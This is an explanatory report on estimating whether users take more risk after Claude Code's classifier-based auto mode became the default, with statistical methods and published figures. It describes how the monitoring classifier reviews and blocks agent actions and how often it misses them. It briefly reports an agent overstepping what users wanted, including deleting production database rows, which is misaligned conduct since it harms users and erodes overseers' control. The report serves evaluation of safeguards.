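# Measuring whether users take more risk after an AI agent safeguard launches for everyone at once

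## Why an all-at-once launch leaves no control group

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A user describes a task in plain language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer. Some of those commands can destroy work or send private data to outsiders, so Claude Code has safeguards meant to stop harmful or irreversible actions. Until August 2026, the default safeguard was the permission prompt, which asked the user to approve or refuse most edits, commands and network requests. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans to auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews most actions before they run.

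How much a safeguard protects users depends partly on how they respond to it. People who believe that something is checking the agent may give it riskier jobs or stop watching it. Evaluators would ordinarily test for this by comparing these users with a control group of similar people who still have the old default. When a safeguard launches for everyone on the same day, no such group exists, so evaluators have to estimate by other means how users would have behaved under the old default.

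### What changed on 14 August, and for whom

According to Anthropic's documentation, each action in auto mode goes through a fixed sequence of checks. The user's own rules, which can allow particular commands, forbid them or require the user's approval, generally apply first. With a few exceptions, the agent can then read files and edit those inside the project folder without review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, mostly shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network operations. By default, the classifier blocks many actions, including running code straight after downloading it, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, mass deletion in cloud storage and changes to live production systems.

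When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for a safer route without involving the user, though it may ask the user directly. Auto mode pauses and the old permission prompts return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action.

Many people could choose auto mode for weeks or months before it became the default in August. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan. According to Anthropic's weekly release digest (2026), it reached the Pro plan in the week of 18 May and three outside cloud platforms in the week of 1 June. A later update to the March post dates general availability to 10 July.

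Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the new default on 7 August. The same day, the company stopped charging subscribers on the affected plans for the classifier's computing overhead, so auto mode became slightly cheaper a week before it became the default. Hall's *PSA* (2026), a notice on the news site 9to5Mac, confirmed on 14 August that the switch had taken effect.

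It covered only new sessions and left out several groups. Most of the later dates below come from the Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026).

| Group | Position on 14 August 2026 | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Team users with no default of their own | Switched to auto mode | None needed |
| Users who had set a different default | Kept it | Switched only if they accepted a one-time prompt |
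| Organisations whose administrators manage the default | Kept it | No automatic switch |
| Customers on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry | Opt-in | 25 September |
| Enterprise and Claude API customers | Opt-in | 28 September |
| Claude Science, a separate Anthropic app | Outside the switch | On by default in notes dated 21 October |
| Most other Claude apps, on Pro, Max and Team | Outside the switch | Planned for the week after 22 October |

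The September dates are best read as one change spread over 25–28 September, because it arrived through software updates that users had to install. Sessions with telemetry off, which do not report usage data to Anthropic, also changed on 25 September. The date for Claude Science comes from Anthropic's release notes (2026). For the remaining apps, Anthropic's update of 22 October gives only "next week". Organisations with a special configuration for health data under HIPAA, a US privacy law, still start in manual mode unless they choose otherwise.

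Even on the three plans, the launch did not affect everyone on the same day. The new default required Claude Code 2.1.228 or later on most systems and 2.1.233 or later on Windows, both released the week of the launch, so anyone who had not updated still got prompts. Users could also leave auto mode with a keystroke. Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions were already starting in a mode that skips almost all permission checks. Users select that mode with a startup flag or a saved setting, both of which override the built-in default, so the launch by itself did not change those sessions. An average over all users will therefore understate any effect on the people whose default changed.

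### Offset and the counterfactual

Offset is the part of a safeguard's expected benefit that is lost because users respond by taking more risk or supervising less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 sessions in every 10,000 contain a harmful action under permission prompts, and that the classifier would cut this to 4 if users worked exactly as before. The expected benefit is 6. If users start handing over riskier jobs and the figure settles at 6, the actual benefit is 4 and the offset is 2, a third of the expected benefit. If the figure settles at 11, the offset is 7, which is more than the whole expected benefit. Offset can be negative if a safeguard makes people more careful.

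More delegation does not by itself count as offset. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the old default as one where "you can't kick off a large task and walk away", and longer unattended runs are part of what the company is selling. A developer who walks away from a harmless job saves an hour at no added risk. Delegation counts as offset when a developer who used to read every command touching the production database stops doing so. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes of that kind.

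The old default did not guarantee careful supervision either. Constant prompts lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop paying close attention to what they approve. If some users had already stopped reading the prompts, they could not reduce their supervision much further after the launch.

To say that users changed because of the launch, an evaluator needs the counterfactual: what the measure would have been after the launch date had the safeguard not launched. For any week *t* after the launch,

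effect in week *t* = observed value in week *t* − counterfactual value in week *t*.

The company's logs record the observed value. The counterfactual value is what they would have recorded over the same weeks without the safeguard. Nobody can look it up, so every method for this problem estimates it.

In the Claude Code case, the counterfactual is that auto mode stayed optional. If Anthropic had left the default alone, more people might still have turned auto mode on each week, particularly once the extra charge was gone. The launch effect is therefore the effect of making auto mode the default instead of an option. Measuring the effect of the classifier itself requires starting from March, when everyone using auto mode had chosen it.

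### A difference of 8 points with no effect behind it

The weeks before the launch are not a reliable substitute for the counterfactual, so subtracting a measure's average over the 8 weeks before from its average over the 8 weeks after can give the wrong estimate of the effect. A figure that Anthropic published with the launch illustrates the problem.

Claude Code users can write allow-rules, lines in a settings file that let certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for Bash, a common shell. Most of these rules were broad. About 43% of users had rules for language interpreters such as Python, which in practice let almost any command through, and another 5% allowed every shell command outright. The share of users with a hand-written rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points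 every 5 weeks. A rising share means that people are letting more commands run without a prompt, so someone looking for offset would plot a series like this one.

Take the growth as a steady 1 point a week and number the weeks so that week 0 is the first after some chosen date. If the share in week 0 is *a*, the share in week *t* is *a* + *t*. The 8 weeks before the date are weeks −8 to −1, with a mean of *a* − 4.5. The 8 weeks from the date onward are weeks 0 to 7, with a mean of *a* + 3.5. The difference is

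(*a* + 3.5) − (*a* − 4.5) = 8 points.

Nothing changed in week 0, and the same 8 points would appear around any date while the trend held. Yet an analyst who happened to pick 14 August could report that users had loosened their rules sharply after the launch. A series that grows by *b* points a week shows a difference of *b* × *n* between two adjoining windows of *n* weeks. Shorter windows shrink the error, to 2 points for two-week windows, but leave so few observations that a holiday or brief curiosity about the new default can determine the result.

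The trend can just as easily hide a real effect. If the launch had cut the share by 8 points from its first day, the two means would be equal and the launch would appear to have had no effect.

Subtracting the trend helps only if the trend would have continued without the launch. This one had to flatten eventually, because a share that starts at 49.5% and gains a point a week passes 100% in just under a year. If it would have flattened in mid-August without the launch, a straight-line projection would overestimate the counterfactual, and a true rise of 3 points over those 8 weeks would be measured as a fall of 5.

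### Why firms switch everyone, and what it costs them

Random assignment would have dealt with all of this. If chance alone decides who gets the new default, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, such as how fast their allow-rules were multiplying, how many users were on holiday, and how many were about to try a new model. Any change that would have happened in August anyway affects both groups. The control group's average in the weeks after the launch therefore estimates what the other group would have done without the new default, and the analyst doesn't need to make assumptions about trends or seasons. The analyst can also use the assignment method to work out how large a gap between the groups could arise by chance.

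Firms have ordinary reasons for not keeping a control group. Some safeguards are security fixes, and withholding a fix from half the users leaves them exposed to a known danger. Support staff, tutorial writers and colleagues on the same project also assume that the product behaves one way. Two engineers who sit together but have different defaults will soon discuss the difference, which spoils the comparison. Customers who pay the same price may object to being randomly assigned weaker protection. Maintaining and testing two versions is also expensive for a product whose changelog shows releases on most working days.

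The security argument is weaker than it looks, even though Anthropic said before the launch that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Such tests measure how well the classifier does on a given set of actions. They cannot establish which actions people will hand to the agent once the classifier is the default, which an experiment could help determine. A firm can also partly address the worry about neighbouring engineers by randomly assigning whole organisations instead of individuals, though this leaves fewer units to compare.

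Anthropic probably had the technical means to hold back a small random group of accounts. Claude Code fetches feature flags, which are remote settings that software companies commonly use to turn a feature on for some accounts and not others. Keeping even 5% of eligible accounts on the old default for six weeks would have created a control group with only a modest downside. The September switch did not create one because Anthropic set the order by plan and provider. An Enterprise customer with a security department and a hobbyist on the Pro plan differ in ways that affect how they use an agent.

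A very large number of users makes the weekly averages precise, but it does not make up for the lack of a control group. The launch is still one event on one date, and whatever else happened that week happened to all of those users.

None of the sources consulted contains a before-and-after analysis of user behaviour around the 14 August switch. The closest published evidence concerns people who chose auto mode early. Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review). Auto mode may cause the increase, but it may equally be that developers who produce a lot of code are the most annoyed by prompts and so the first to turn them off. Customer accounts have the same limitation. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that were using auto mode before the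 default changed. At one of them, the payroll firm Gusto, the classifier denied actions in about 10% of sessions from mid-May, but there is no earlier figure to compare this with because no classifier was running before then. Anthropic's safety tests, including a controlled study with paid testers, also predate the switch.

### Two ways to estimate the missing path

Without a control group, an evaluator can get a counterfactual either from the series' own past or from other series that the launch did not affect.

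To extend the series' own past, analysts fit its pattern up to 13 August, project it forward, and compare the projection with what happened. Statisticians call this design an interrupted time series and usually analyze it with segmented regression, which fits one line before the launch and another after it. The design needs only one series, but that series must be long enough to show its trend. It also makes the strong assumption that the old pattern would have continued without the launch. That assumption fails if the curve was about to flatten anyway, or if something else, such as another new feature, affected the series in the same weeks.

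Another approach is to find products or user groups that kept their old default and use their movement after 14 August to estimate how the treated series would have moved without the launch. A synthetic control is a weighted average of such untreated series, chosen to match the treated series before the launch. If a new model or the end of the summer holidays changes behaviour everywhere, the comparison series change too, so the estimate accounts for it, which a projection from the past cannot do. The method instead assumes that, without the launch, the treated and untreated groups would have kept moving alike, and that the launch did not affect the untreated groups. The Claude Code case also leaves little time for comparison, because customers on the outside cloud platforms stayed opt-in for exactly six weeks.

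The allow-rule share shows how a trend projection and a comparison group can give different estimates. Suppose its mean had risen by 10 points between the 8 weeks before the launch and the 8 weeks after. Extending the old trend accounts for 8 of those points, which leaves an effect of 2. If the share in a comparable group that kept its old default had risen by only 5 points over the same weeks, the estimated effect would be 5. The 3-point gap between the estimates could mean that growth was slowing everywhere, in which case the trend projection is too high. It could also mean that the two groups were never following the same trend. Only a longer record of both groups before August could help to tell which explanation is right.

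## Choosing measures that can show offset

Trend projections and comparison groups both need an outcome measure, and those a coding agent records most readily are often the least suitable. Auto mode changes many of them directly, whatever its users do. An evaluator looking for offset needs measures that would have stayed the same if people had kept delegating and supervising as before.

### Changes that happen by design

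A mechanical effect is a change in a measure that the safeguard causes by design, without changing what users choose to do. For example, auto mode is designed to remove prompts, so a steep fall in prompts per session after 14 August would show only that the software works as intended.

Uninterrupted run time has the same defect. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Auto mode removes most of the prompts that stop a manual session until somebody answers. It also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation, and this lengthens runs further. Some of the increase may come from people handing over longer jobs, but the ninefold figure doesn't show how much.

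The launch also affects settings files. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. That button appears only in permission prompts, so people who no longer see prompts can't click it. Growth in this figure should therefore slow after the launch even if nobody has become more cautious. The figure also includes anyone who has ever done either thing, so users who later become more careful are still counted.

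Logging can also produce mechanical effects. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) compared students who operated a web application by hand with students who could ask an AI assistant to do it. After each successful request, the application moved the student to the relevant page and logged that move as one of the student's own page navigations. The assistant groups therefore looked more active than they were. This error made the measured reduction in manual navigation too small, so the finding that assistants reduce it still holds.

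An evaluator can estimate a mechanical effect by running the actions recorded in July through the classifier and recalculating the measure as if auto mode had been on. The users' choices are fixed in this replay, so any difference is mechanical. The replay is only approximate, because Claude would have tried another route after each block and the old records don't contain that route.

### Why the approval rate changes meaning

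The approval rate is the share of permission prompts shown to users that they accept. A very high rate can suggest that users are hardly reviewing prompts, but a safeguard that removes most prompts also changes which ones are counted, so the rate can change even if users are as careful as before.

Suppose a hypothetical group of users sees 1,000 prompts a week. Of these, 940 concern routine actions, and the users approve them all. The other 60 concern doubtful actions, and the users approve half. Then a classifier takes over all the routine actions and 40 of the doubtful ones, which leaves 20 prompts.

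| Situation | Prompts shown | Prompts approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |
| After, with users as careful as before | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| After, with users approving 70% of doubtful actions | 20 | 14 | 70% |

In the last row, users have become much less careful, yet their approval rate is 27 points lower than before the launch. An analyst who compared the two approval rates would wrongly report that users had become more careful.

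Data from Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, suggest how few prompts can remain. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes an optional feature, launched in November 2026, that passes approvals to an AI reviewer. During a week of internal use, permission rules settled about 70% of actions and the reviewer handled the other 30%. It referred about 2% of its share to the user, or roughly 0.6% of all actions. In an earlier sample without the feature, Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of tool calls, the individual actions that an agent takes. The reviewer refers an action when it can't decide, so the remaining prompts concern doubtful cases. Claude Code gets a similar result in a different way, by returning to ordinary prompts only after repeated blocks.

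A fairer comparison would use the approval rate on prompts that appear under both defaults, such as those a user's own rules require before Claude pushes code to a shared repository. However, people who write such rules are probably more careful than most users.

The analyst also has to separate the user's decisions from the software's. Claude Code can export usage data to a customer's own monitoring system, so a large customer could study its own staff. Anthropic's monitoring documentation lists separate labels for a one-time approval, a lasting approval, a refusal and a dismissed prompt. A single label, "config", covers automatic decisions, whether they come from a user's rule or from the permission mode. Counting "config" acceptances as user approvals would overstate how often users approved actions themselves.

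Even a clean approval rate is hard to interpret. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference, and that refusing one action differs from rejecting the whole approach. Practitioners also supervise by setting limits beforehand and checking the work afterwards, neither of which affects the approval rate.

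### Seven candidate measures

Delegation measures show how much work users hand to the agent or how risky that work is, and supervision measures show how closely users check it. The table lists examples of both.

| Measure | What it captures | What moves it mechanically | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of the tasks delegated | The damage a task could do if the agent went wrong | Blocks and retries, if graders score actions instead of requests | A new grading model can change the scores |
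| Access granted | The files, credentials and services within the agent's reach | Auto mode suspends broad allow-rules | The agent may never use the access |
| Interruptions per hour of agent work | Whether someone is watching and steps in | Objections once made at prompts become interruptions | A more reliable agent needs fewer interruptions |
| Plan rejections | Scrutiny of an approach before work starts | Plan mode is one keystroke further away from auto mode | The people who still request plans may be unusually careful |
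| Sessions started with checks bypassed | Work done with almost no safeguard | A one-time question invites some users to switch to auto mode | A fall can coincide with riskier work in other modes |
| Parallel sessions | How thinly users spread their attention | Jobs no longer wait at prompts, so they overlap differently | Harmless jobs count as much as dangerous ones |
| Review of results before use | The last check before code takes effect | Blocked actions leave fewer changes to inspect | Opening a file does not prove that anyone read it |

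The risk of the tasks users delegate is the closest measure of offset. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a way to score it. The researchers had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls from the company's public API on a scale from 1, where a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, where it could cause substantial harm. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. The researchers consider the scores more useful for comparing actions with one another than as absolute values.

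An evaluation of auto mode should score the user's request rather than the agent's actions. After a block, Claude looks for a safer route, which lowers the risk score of its actions even if the user asked for something just as dangerous. The same grading model should score every week's requests, using the same instructions. The share of tasks above a fixed threshold is a better summary than the mean. If 1% of tasks score 8 and the rest score 2, the mean is 2.06. Doubling the dangerous tasks raises the mean only to 2.12, but it doubles the share above a threshold of, say, 5.

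Counts of delegated tasks can't replace risk scores. Dizon and colleagues expected people to use the assistant less for operations that could destroy data, but found no significant relationship between the type of operation and the amount of assistant use. People made somewhat more requests for deletions than for updates. The researchers point out that people may respond to risk by using an assistant more carefully, which a count can't detect.

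The access granted to an agent is easier to observe, because an organisation can list the settings and credentials that grant it. A useful measure counts new access to important systems, such as a production database, and records whether the agent used it. Auto mode suspends broad allow-rules but leaves them in the settings file, so a count from that file overstates what the agent can do without review.

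Interruptions should be measured per hour of agent work, because the rate per turn can rise just because turns get longer. Anthropic reports interruptions per turn, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Suppose someone interrupts once every two hours of agent work. If turns last 3 minutes, that person interrupts one turn in 40, or 2.5%. If auto mode lengthens turns to 12 minutes, the same person interrupts one turn in 10, so the rate per turn quadruples with no change in attention.

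Those hours should exclude time the agent spends waiting. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code telemetry from companies, describes an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build process to finish. The same data could not show whether a user had interrupted the agent or only added information, so an evaluator would need more detailed records to count interruptions.

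The hourly interruption rate should still rise after the launch, because users who dislike an action in auto mode have to interrupt it, whereas under the old default they could refuse it at the prompt. Supervision could therefore have dropped even if the rate stays flat after 14 August. Adding refusals and interruptions together helps, but the classifier will now block some actions that users would otherwise have refused themselves.

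Plan rejections have a similar selection problem. In plan mode, Claude proposes an approach and waits for approval before editing anything. The user still makes that decision, so the rejection rate is less vulnerable than the ordinary approval rate. But reaching plan mode takes three presses of the mode-switching shortcut when a session opens in auto mode, compared with two from the old default. If casual users stop using plan mode as a result, the rejection rate may rise even though the remaining users are no stricter than before. Reporting the rejection rate together with the number of sessions that include a plan would expose this.

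A fall in sessions that start with checks bypassed would be good, since some users would have moved from almost no safeguard to the classifier. But it could also create a false sign of offset in auto mode. If people who used to bypass the checks bring their risky work into auto mode, the average risk of auto mode sessions rises even though nobody is taking more risk. Measuring all sessions from the affected accounts, whatever the mode, avoids this problem.

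Some users switch out of auto mode for sensitive work. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he does this for production infrastructure and verifies each call by hand. Claude Code logs these switches. If users switched out for a shrinking share of their production work over the autumn, they would probably be supervising less. There is little data on this from before the launch, however, because people already working manually had no auto mode to leave.

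Parallel sessions matter because nobody can watch several agents closely at once. A Nuro engineer quoted by Vorwerck usually runs three or four and checks in when needed. Removing waits at prompts changes the number of parallel sessions even if users run the same jobs, and the direction depends on whether the analyst counts open sessions or working ones. Fewer open sessions overlap because jobs finish sooner, but more of those that overlap are working at the same moment, since one might previously have been stuck at a prompt. The number working at once is the better guide to divided attention, provided the analyst also checks whether the extra jobs carry any risk.

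An evaluator can't infer how closely users review an agent's actions from how closely they review its results. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Chance could easily explain that difference. Developers who granted more autonomy also did not appear to compensate with more safeguards. These are developers' own accounts, collected in August and September 2026, so they can't serve as a baseline from before the launch.

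Time per review can fall even if developers spend no less time reviewing overall. If they produced 25% more pull requests but kept their total reviewing time the same, the time per pull request would fall by 20%. That could still be real offset if the extra code is risky. Later review also cannot undo an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer.

Whatever the measure, the evaluator should follow the same people before and after the launch, because a change in who uses the product can shift its averages considerably even if no individual changes their habits. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%. Dizon and colleagues traced about half the variation in assistant use to differences between participants.

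### Published baselines and what they count

Anthropic and Amazon have published a few figures that roughly indicate normal behaviour. The Claude Code figures on experience come from Anthropic's February study of autonomy, and the other Claude Code figures come from its August announcement. The Kiro figures come from Giri and Raina and cover one week of interactive sessions in the command-line version.

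| Product | Figure | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97% | Permission prompts that users approved |
| Claude Code | 39% | Plans presented for approval that users rejected |
| Claude Code | 25% | Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode |
| Claude Code | About 20%, rising to over 40% | Sessions with full auto-approval, for users with under 50 sessions and for those with about 750 |
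| Claude Code | 5%, rising to about 9% | Turns that users interrupted, for users with around 10 sessions and for more experienced users |
| Kiro | 97.1% | Permission requests that users approved |
| Kiro | 13.4% | Sessions that started with all tools trusted, so that Kiro asked for no approvals |

None of these is a weekly series, so none can establish a trend by itself. Anthropic's earlier engineering post gave an approval rate of 93%, which would mean refusals fell from 7% to 3% of prompts by August. Users may have become less attentive, careful users may have moved to auto mode, or new allow-rules may have changed which prompts appeared. Neither figure comes with the dates or the mix of commands needed to distinguish these explanations.

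The overall share of fully auto-approved sessions can also change because the mix of new and experienced users changes. Suppose that new users fully auto-approve 20% of their sessions and experienced users 40%, and that each group accounts for half of all sessions. The overall share is then 30%. If new users grow to account for 70% of sessions, it falls to 26%, although nobody has become more cautious. This could easily happen, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The increase in auto-approval with experience may also be partly due to selection, because people who complete 750 sessions probably differed from occasional users to begin with.

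The meaning of "auto-approve" has also changed. Anthropic published that measure before auto mode existed. An analyst who now counted every auto mode session as auto-approved would find a very large jump in August, almost all of it caused by how the sessions were counted. Sessions with no review need a separate category from sessions the classifier reviews.

### How much offset would cancel the benefit

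How much a change in behaviour matters depends on its size relative to the safeguard's benefit. The best published numbers for this comparison come from Anthropic's controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, recruited by a research vendor for a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

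The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only 6 that a tester had stopped. The testers also became less attentive over a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat.

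Let *p* be the share of dangerous commands that get through under permission prompts, and *c* the share that get through the classifier. Let *r* be the number of dangerous attempts after the launch, divided by the number that would have occurred without it. For each original attempt,

expected benefit = *p* − *c*

actual benefit = *p* − *r* × *c*

offset = (*r* − 1) × *c*

offset as a share of the expected benefit = (*r* − 1) × *c* / (*p* − *c*).

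The study gives *p* = 0.864 and *c* = 0.11, so the expected benefit is 0.754, or about 75 fewer dangerous commands getting through per 100 attempts. If users responded by delegating riskier work and attempts rose by half, the classifier would let through 16.5 dangerous commands for every 100 original attempts instead of 11. That offset, 0.055 per original attempt, is about 7% of the expected benefit. Attempts would have to rise to *p*/*c*, or about 7.9 times their former number, to cancel the benefit completely.

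The result depends heavily on both rates. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted. The next table applies that rate and others to the same 50% rise in attempts. The last two rows use invented catch rates for more careful reviewers.

| Assumption | Gets through before | Gets through after | Offset as share of expected benefit | Rise in attempts that cancels the benefit |
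|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester study | 86.4% | 11% | 7% | 7.9-fold |
| Testers late in a long session | 95% | 11% | 7% | 8.6-fold |
| Classifier misses 17% | 86.4% | 17% | 12% | 5.1-fold |
| Reviewer catches half | 50% | 11% | 14% | 4.5-fold |
| Reviewer catches 80%, classifier misses 17% | 20% | 17% | 283% | 1.2-fold |

A rise of about a fifth in risky delegation could wipe out the benefit for a user who had been reading prompts closely, while even a large rise would leave most of it intact for a user who had been clicking through them. Anthropic made a related point in the same post, calling the switch "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. An average over all users could show a clear net benefit even if the most careful users, who may well handle the most sensitive systems, are worse off.

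The tester study's limits affect these calculations. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake may look like ordinary work to both the user and the classifier. The testers worked in a special environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose and perhaps less reason to read each prompt. The formula also holds *c* constant, but if users start delegating unfamiliar kinds of work, the classifier may face more dangerous commands and miss a larger share of them.

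The study also leaves out other forms of review, such as watching the agent's output or checking a script before running it. Suppose these checks would originally have stopped 40% of the dangerous commands that got past the first safeguard, and the other 60% would have done damage. If users relax and the checks stop only 10%, then 90% do damage, which is 1.5 times the original share. In the formula, this has the same effect as a 50% rise in attempts. If both happen, *r* becomes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the offset rises to about 18% of the expected benefit.

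### From exposure to harm

The seven measures describe exposure, meaning the opportunities for harm. A risky task does damage only if the agent attempts something dangerous, the classifier misses it, and no one catches it in time. A 20% rise in risky tasks therefore need not produce 20% more harm, particularly if a new model makes fewer mistakes, but it does show that users are relying on the safeguard more than they used to.

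Evaluators measure exposure because serious harm is rare. In the earlier invented example, 4 in 10,000 sessions are harmful if behaviour is unchanged and 6 in 10,000 if users delegate more riskily. A company with 10,000 sessions a week would have to distinguish 4 incidents from 6, when chance alone typically moves such a count by about 2. Changes in delegation appear in far more sessions, so evaluators can detect them much sooner.

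Anthropic has published one comparison of harm in real use. It covers sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that allowed such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

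These percentages describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean about 6 harmful manual sessions and 7 harmful auto mode sessions. The comparison was also made before auto mode became the default, so its auto mode users, like those in the pull-request figures, had chosen the mode themselves. An evaluator could avoid relying on flags by grading a random sample of all sessions each week, but the sample would have to be very large to contain more than a few serious cases.

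## Segmented regression step by step

In segmented regression, the line fitted to the weeks before the launch continues past it as the counterfactual.

### The model and an invented series

The standard model is

*Y*(*t*) = β0 + β1·*t* + β2·*D*(*t*) + β3·(*t* − *T*)·*D*(*t*) + error.

*Y*(*t*) is the measure in week *t*, and *T* is the first week of the launch. *D*(*t*) works as a switch, with the value 0 before week *T* and 1 from then on. The other terms are:

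- β0, the level of the series in week 0.
- β1, the weekly growth before the launch.
- β2, the level change: the immediate jump at the launch, measured from where the old line would have been that week.
- β3, the slope change: weekly growth after the launch minus weekly growth before it.
- The error, which covers everything else that moves a week's value off the line.

An invented series shows how the terms work. It records the percentage of new sessions in which users give a coding agent write access to a production system. Weeks 0 to 25 come before the launch and weeks 26 to 37 after it, so *T* = 26. The coefficients are β0 = 10.0, β1 = 0.10, β2 = 1.2 and β3 = 0.05. Leaving out the error for now, the model gives these values:

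| Week | Without the launch | With the launch | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.50% | Not yet launched | None |
| 26 | 12.60% | 13.80% | 1.20 |
| 31 | 13.10% | 14.55% | 1.45 |
| 37 | 13.70% | 15.45% | 1.75 |

The counterfactual is β0 + β1·*t*, which is 10.0 + 0.10 × 26 = 12.6% in week 26. Subtracting it from the full model leaves β2 + β3·(*t* − *T*), which is 1.2 + 0.05 × 11 = 1.75 points in week 37. The average over the 12 weeks is 1.475 points, or roughly 15 extra sessions with write access per 1,000.

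A plain before-and-after comparison would give a much larger number, 3.375 points, because the mean rose from 11.25% before the launch to 14.625% after it. The old trend accounts for 1.90 of those points.

The first week should begin on the launch date, so that no week mixes the old default with the new one. For the switch on Friday, 14 August 2026, each week should run from Friday to Thursday.

*Segmented regression analysis of interrupted time series studies in medication use research* (Wagner, Soumerai and colleagues, 2002) applies this model to a limit on prescriptions in New Hampshire. In 1981, the state's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes, stopped paying for more than three prescriptions per patient per month. The patients studied had been getting about five a month, with almost no trend. Six months later they were getting 2.8, which was 46%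 below the counterfactual of 5.2. A change that large is easy to see on a graph. Offset after a change of software default will probably be much smaller, so the estimate will depend more on how the analyst sets up the model.

The size of the jump depends slightly on how the weeks are numbered. Wagner and colleagues count the first period after a change as 1, whereas the formula above counts it as 0. With their numbering, the invented jump of 1.2 would become 1.15, but the lines and the effect in every week would stay the same.

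### A coding error that hides the jump

A more serious mistake is to multiply *D*(*t*) by *t* instead of by *t* − *T*. In the invented series, the line after the launch is 9.9 + 0.15·*t*. With the wrong term, the software still finds that line, but the coefficient on *D* becomes

1.2 − 0.05 × 26 = −0.1.

The value −0.1 is the gap between the two lines when both are extended back to week 0, half a year before the launch. An analyst who reads it as the level change will mistakenly report that the jump was about zero.

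The mistake also inflates the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance. Suppose weekly values scatter around the lines by about 0.44 points and each week's error is independent of the others. The estimate of the true jump, 1.2, then has a standard error of 0.30. The standard error of the −0.1 coefficient is about 1.19, because the short line after the launch has to be extended back 26 weeks.

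*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), a standard guide to the method, printed the formula with the wrong term, *t*, and described β2 as the level change. The *Corrigendum* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2020) replaced *t* with the time since the intervention and corrected the accompanying code for R, a statistics program.

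*Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 153 studies of medicine use published in 2021. Only 60 reported their regression model, and 15 of those still misread the level change in this way.

The documentation for CausalPy, a Python library for estimating causal effects, warns in *Piecewise Interrupted Time Series (Segmented Regression)* that using the wrong term gives incorrect estimates of the level change. In *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses*, Wang, Nonzee and colleagues (2025) show that the model is the same with either term and that the error comes from misreading the coefficient. Their example is heart-attack admissions after Sicily's smoking ban. The immediate change was −0.25 per 1,000 people (standard error 0.08), while the gap at the start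 of the study was −0.29 (standard error 0.22). An analyst who mistook the second number for the immediate change would have missed a clear effect.

An analyst can recover the jump from the wrong version by adding β3·*T* to the coefficient on *D*, but must then do a further calculation to get its standard error. Using *t* − *T* from the start is easier. Plotting both lines also exposes the mistake, since a jump of 1.2 points is visible at week 26.

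### Choosing the effect shape before seeing the data

The standard model allows a jump and a change of slope, but users may respond in other ways. An analyst can adapt the terms to several shapes:

| Shape | Behaviour that could produce it | How to model it |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | Users grant more access as soon as the default changes | Use only the β2 term |
| Slope change | Each week without an accident makes users a little more trusting | Use only the β3 term |
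| Jump and slope change | Some users react at once and others gradually | Use both terms |
| Delayed change | Users keep their old habits until a few long jobs have gone well | Start the terms later, for example at *T* + 4 |
| Temporary change | Users experiment with the new mode and then lose interest | Set *D* to 1 for a few weeks only |
| Growth that levels off | Trust builds for two months and then settles | Stop the count of weeks since launch at 8 |

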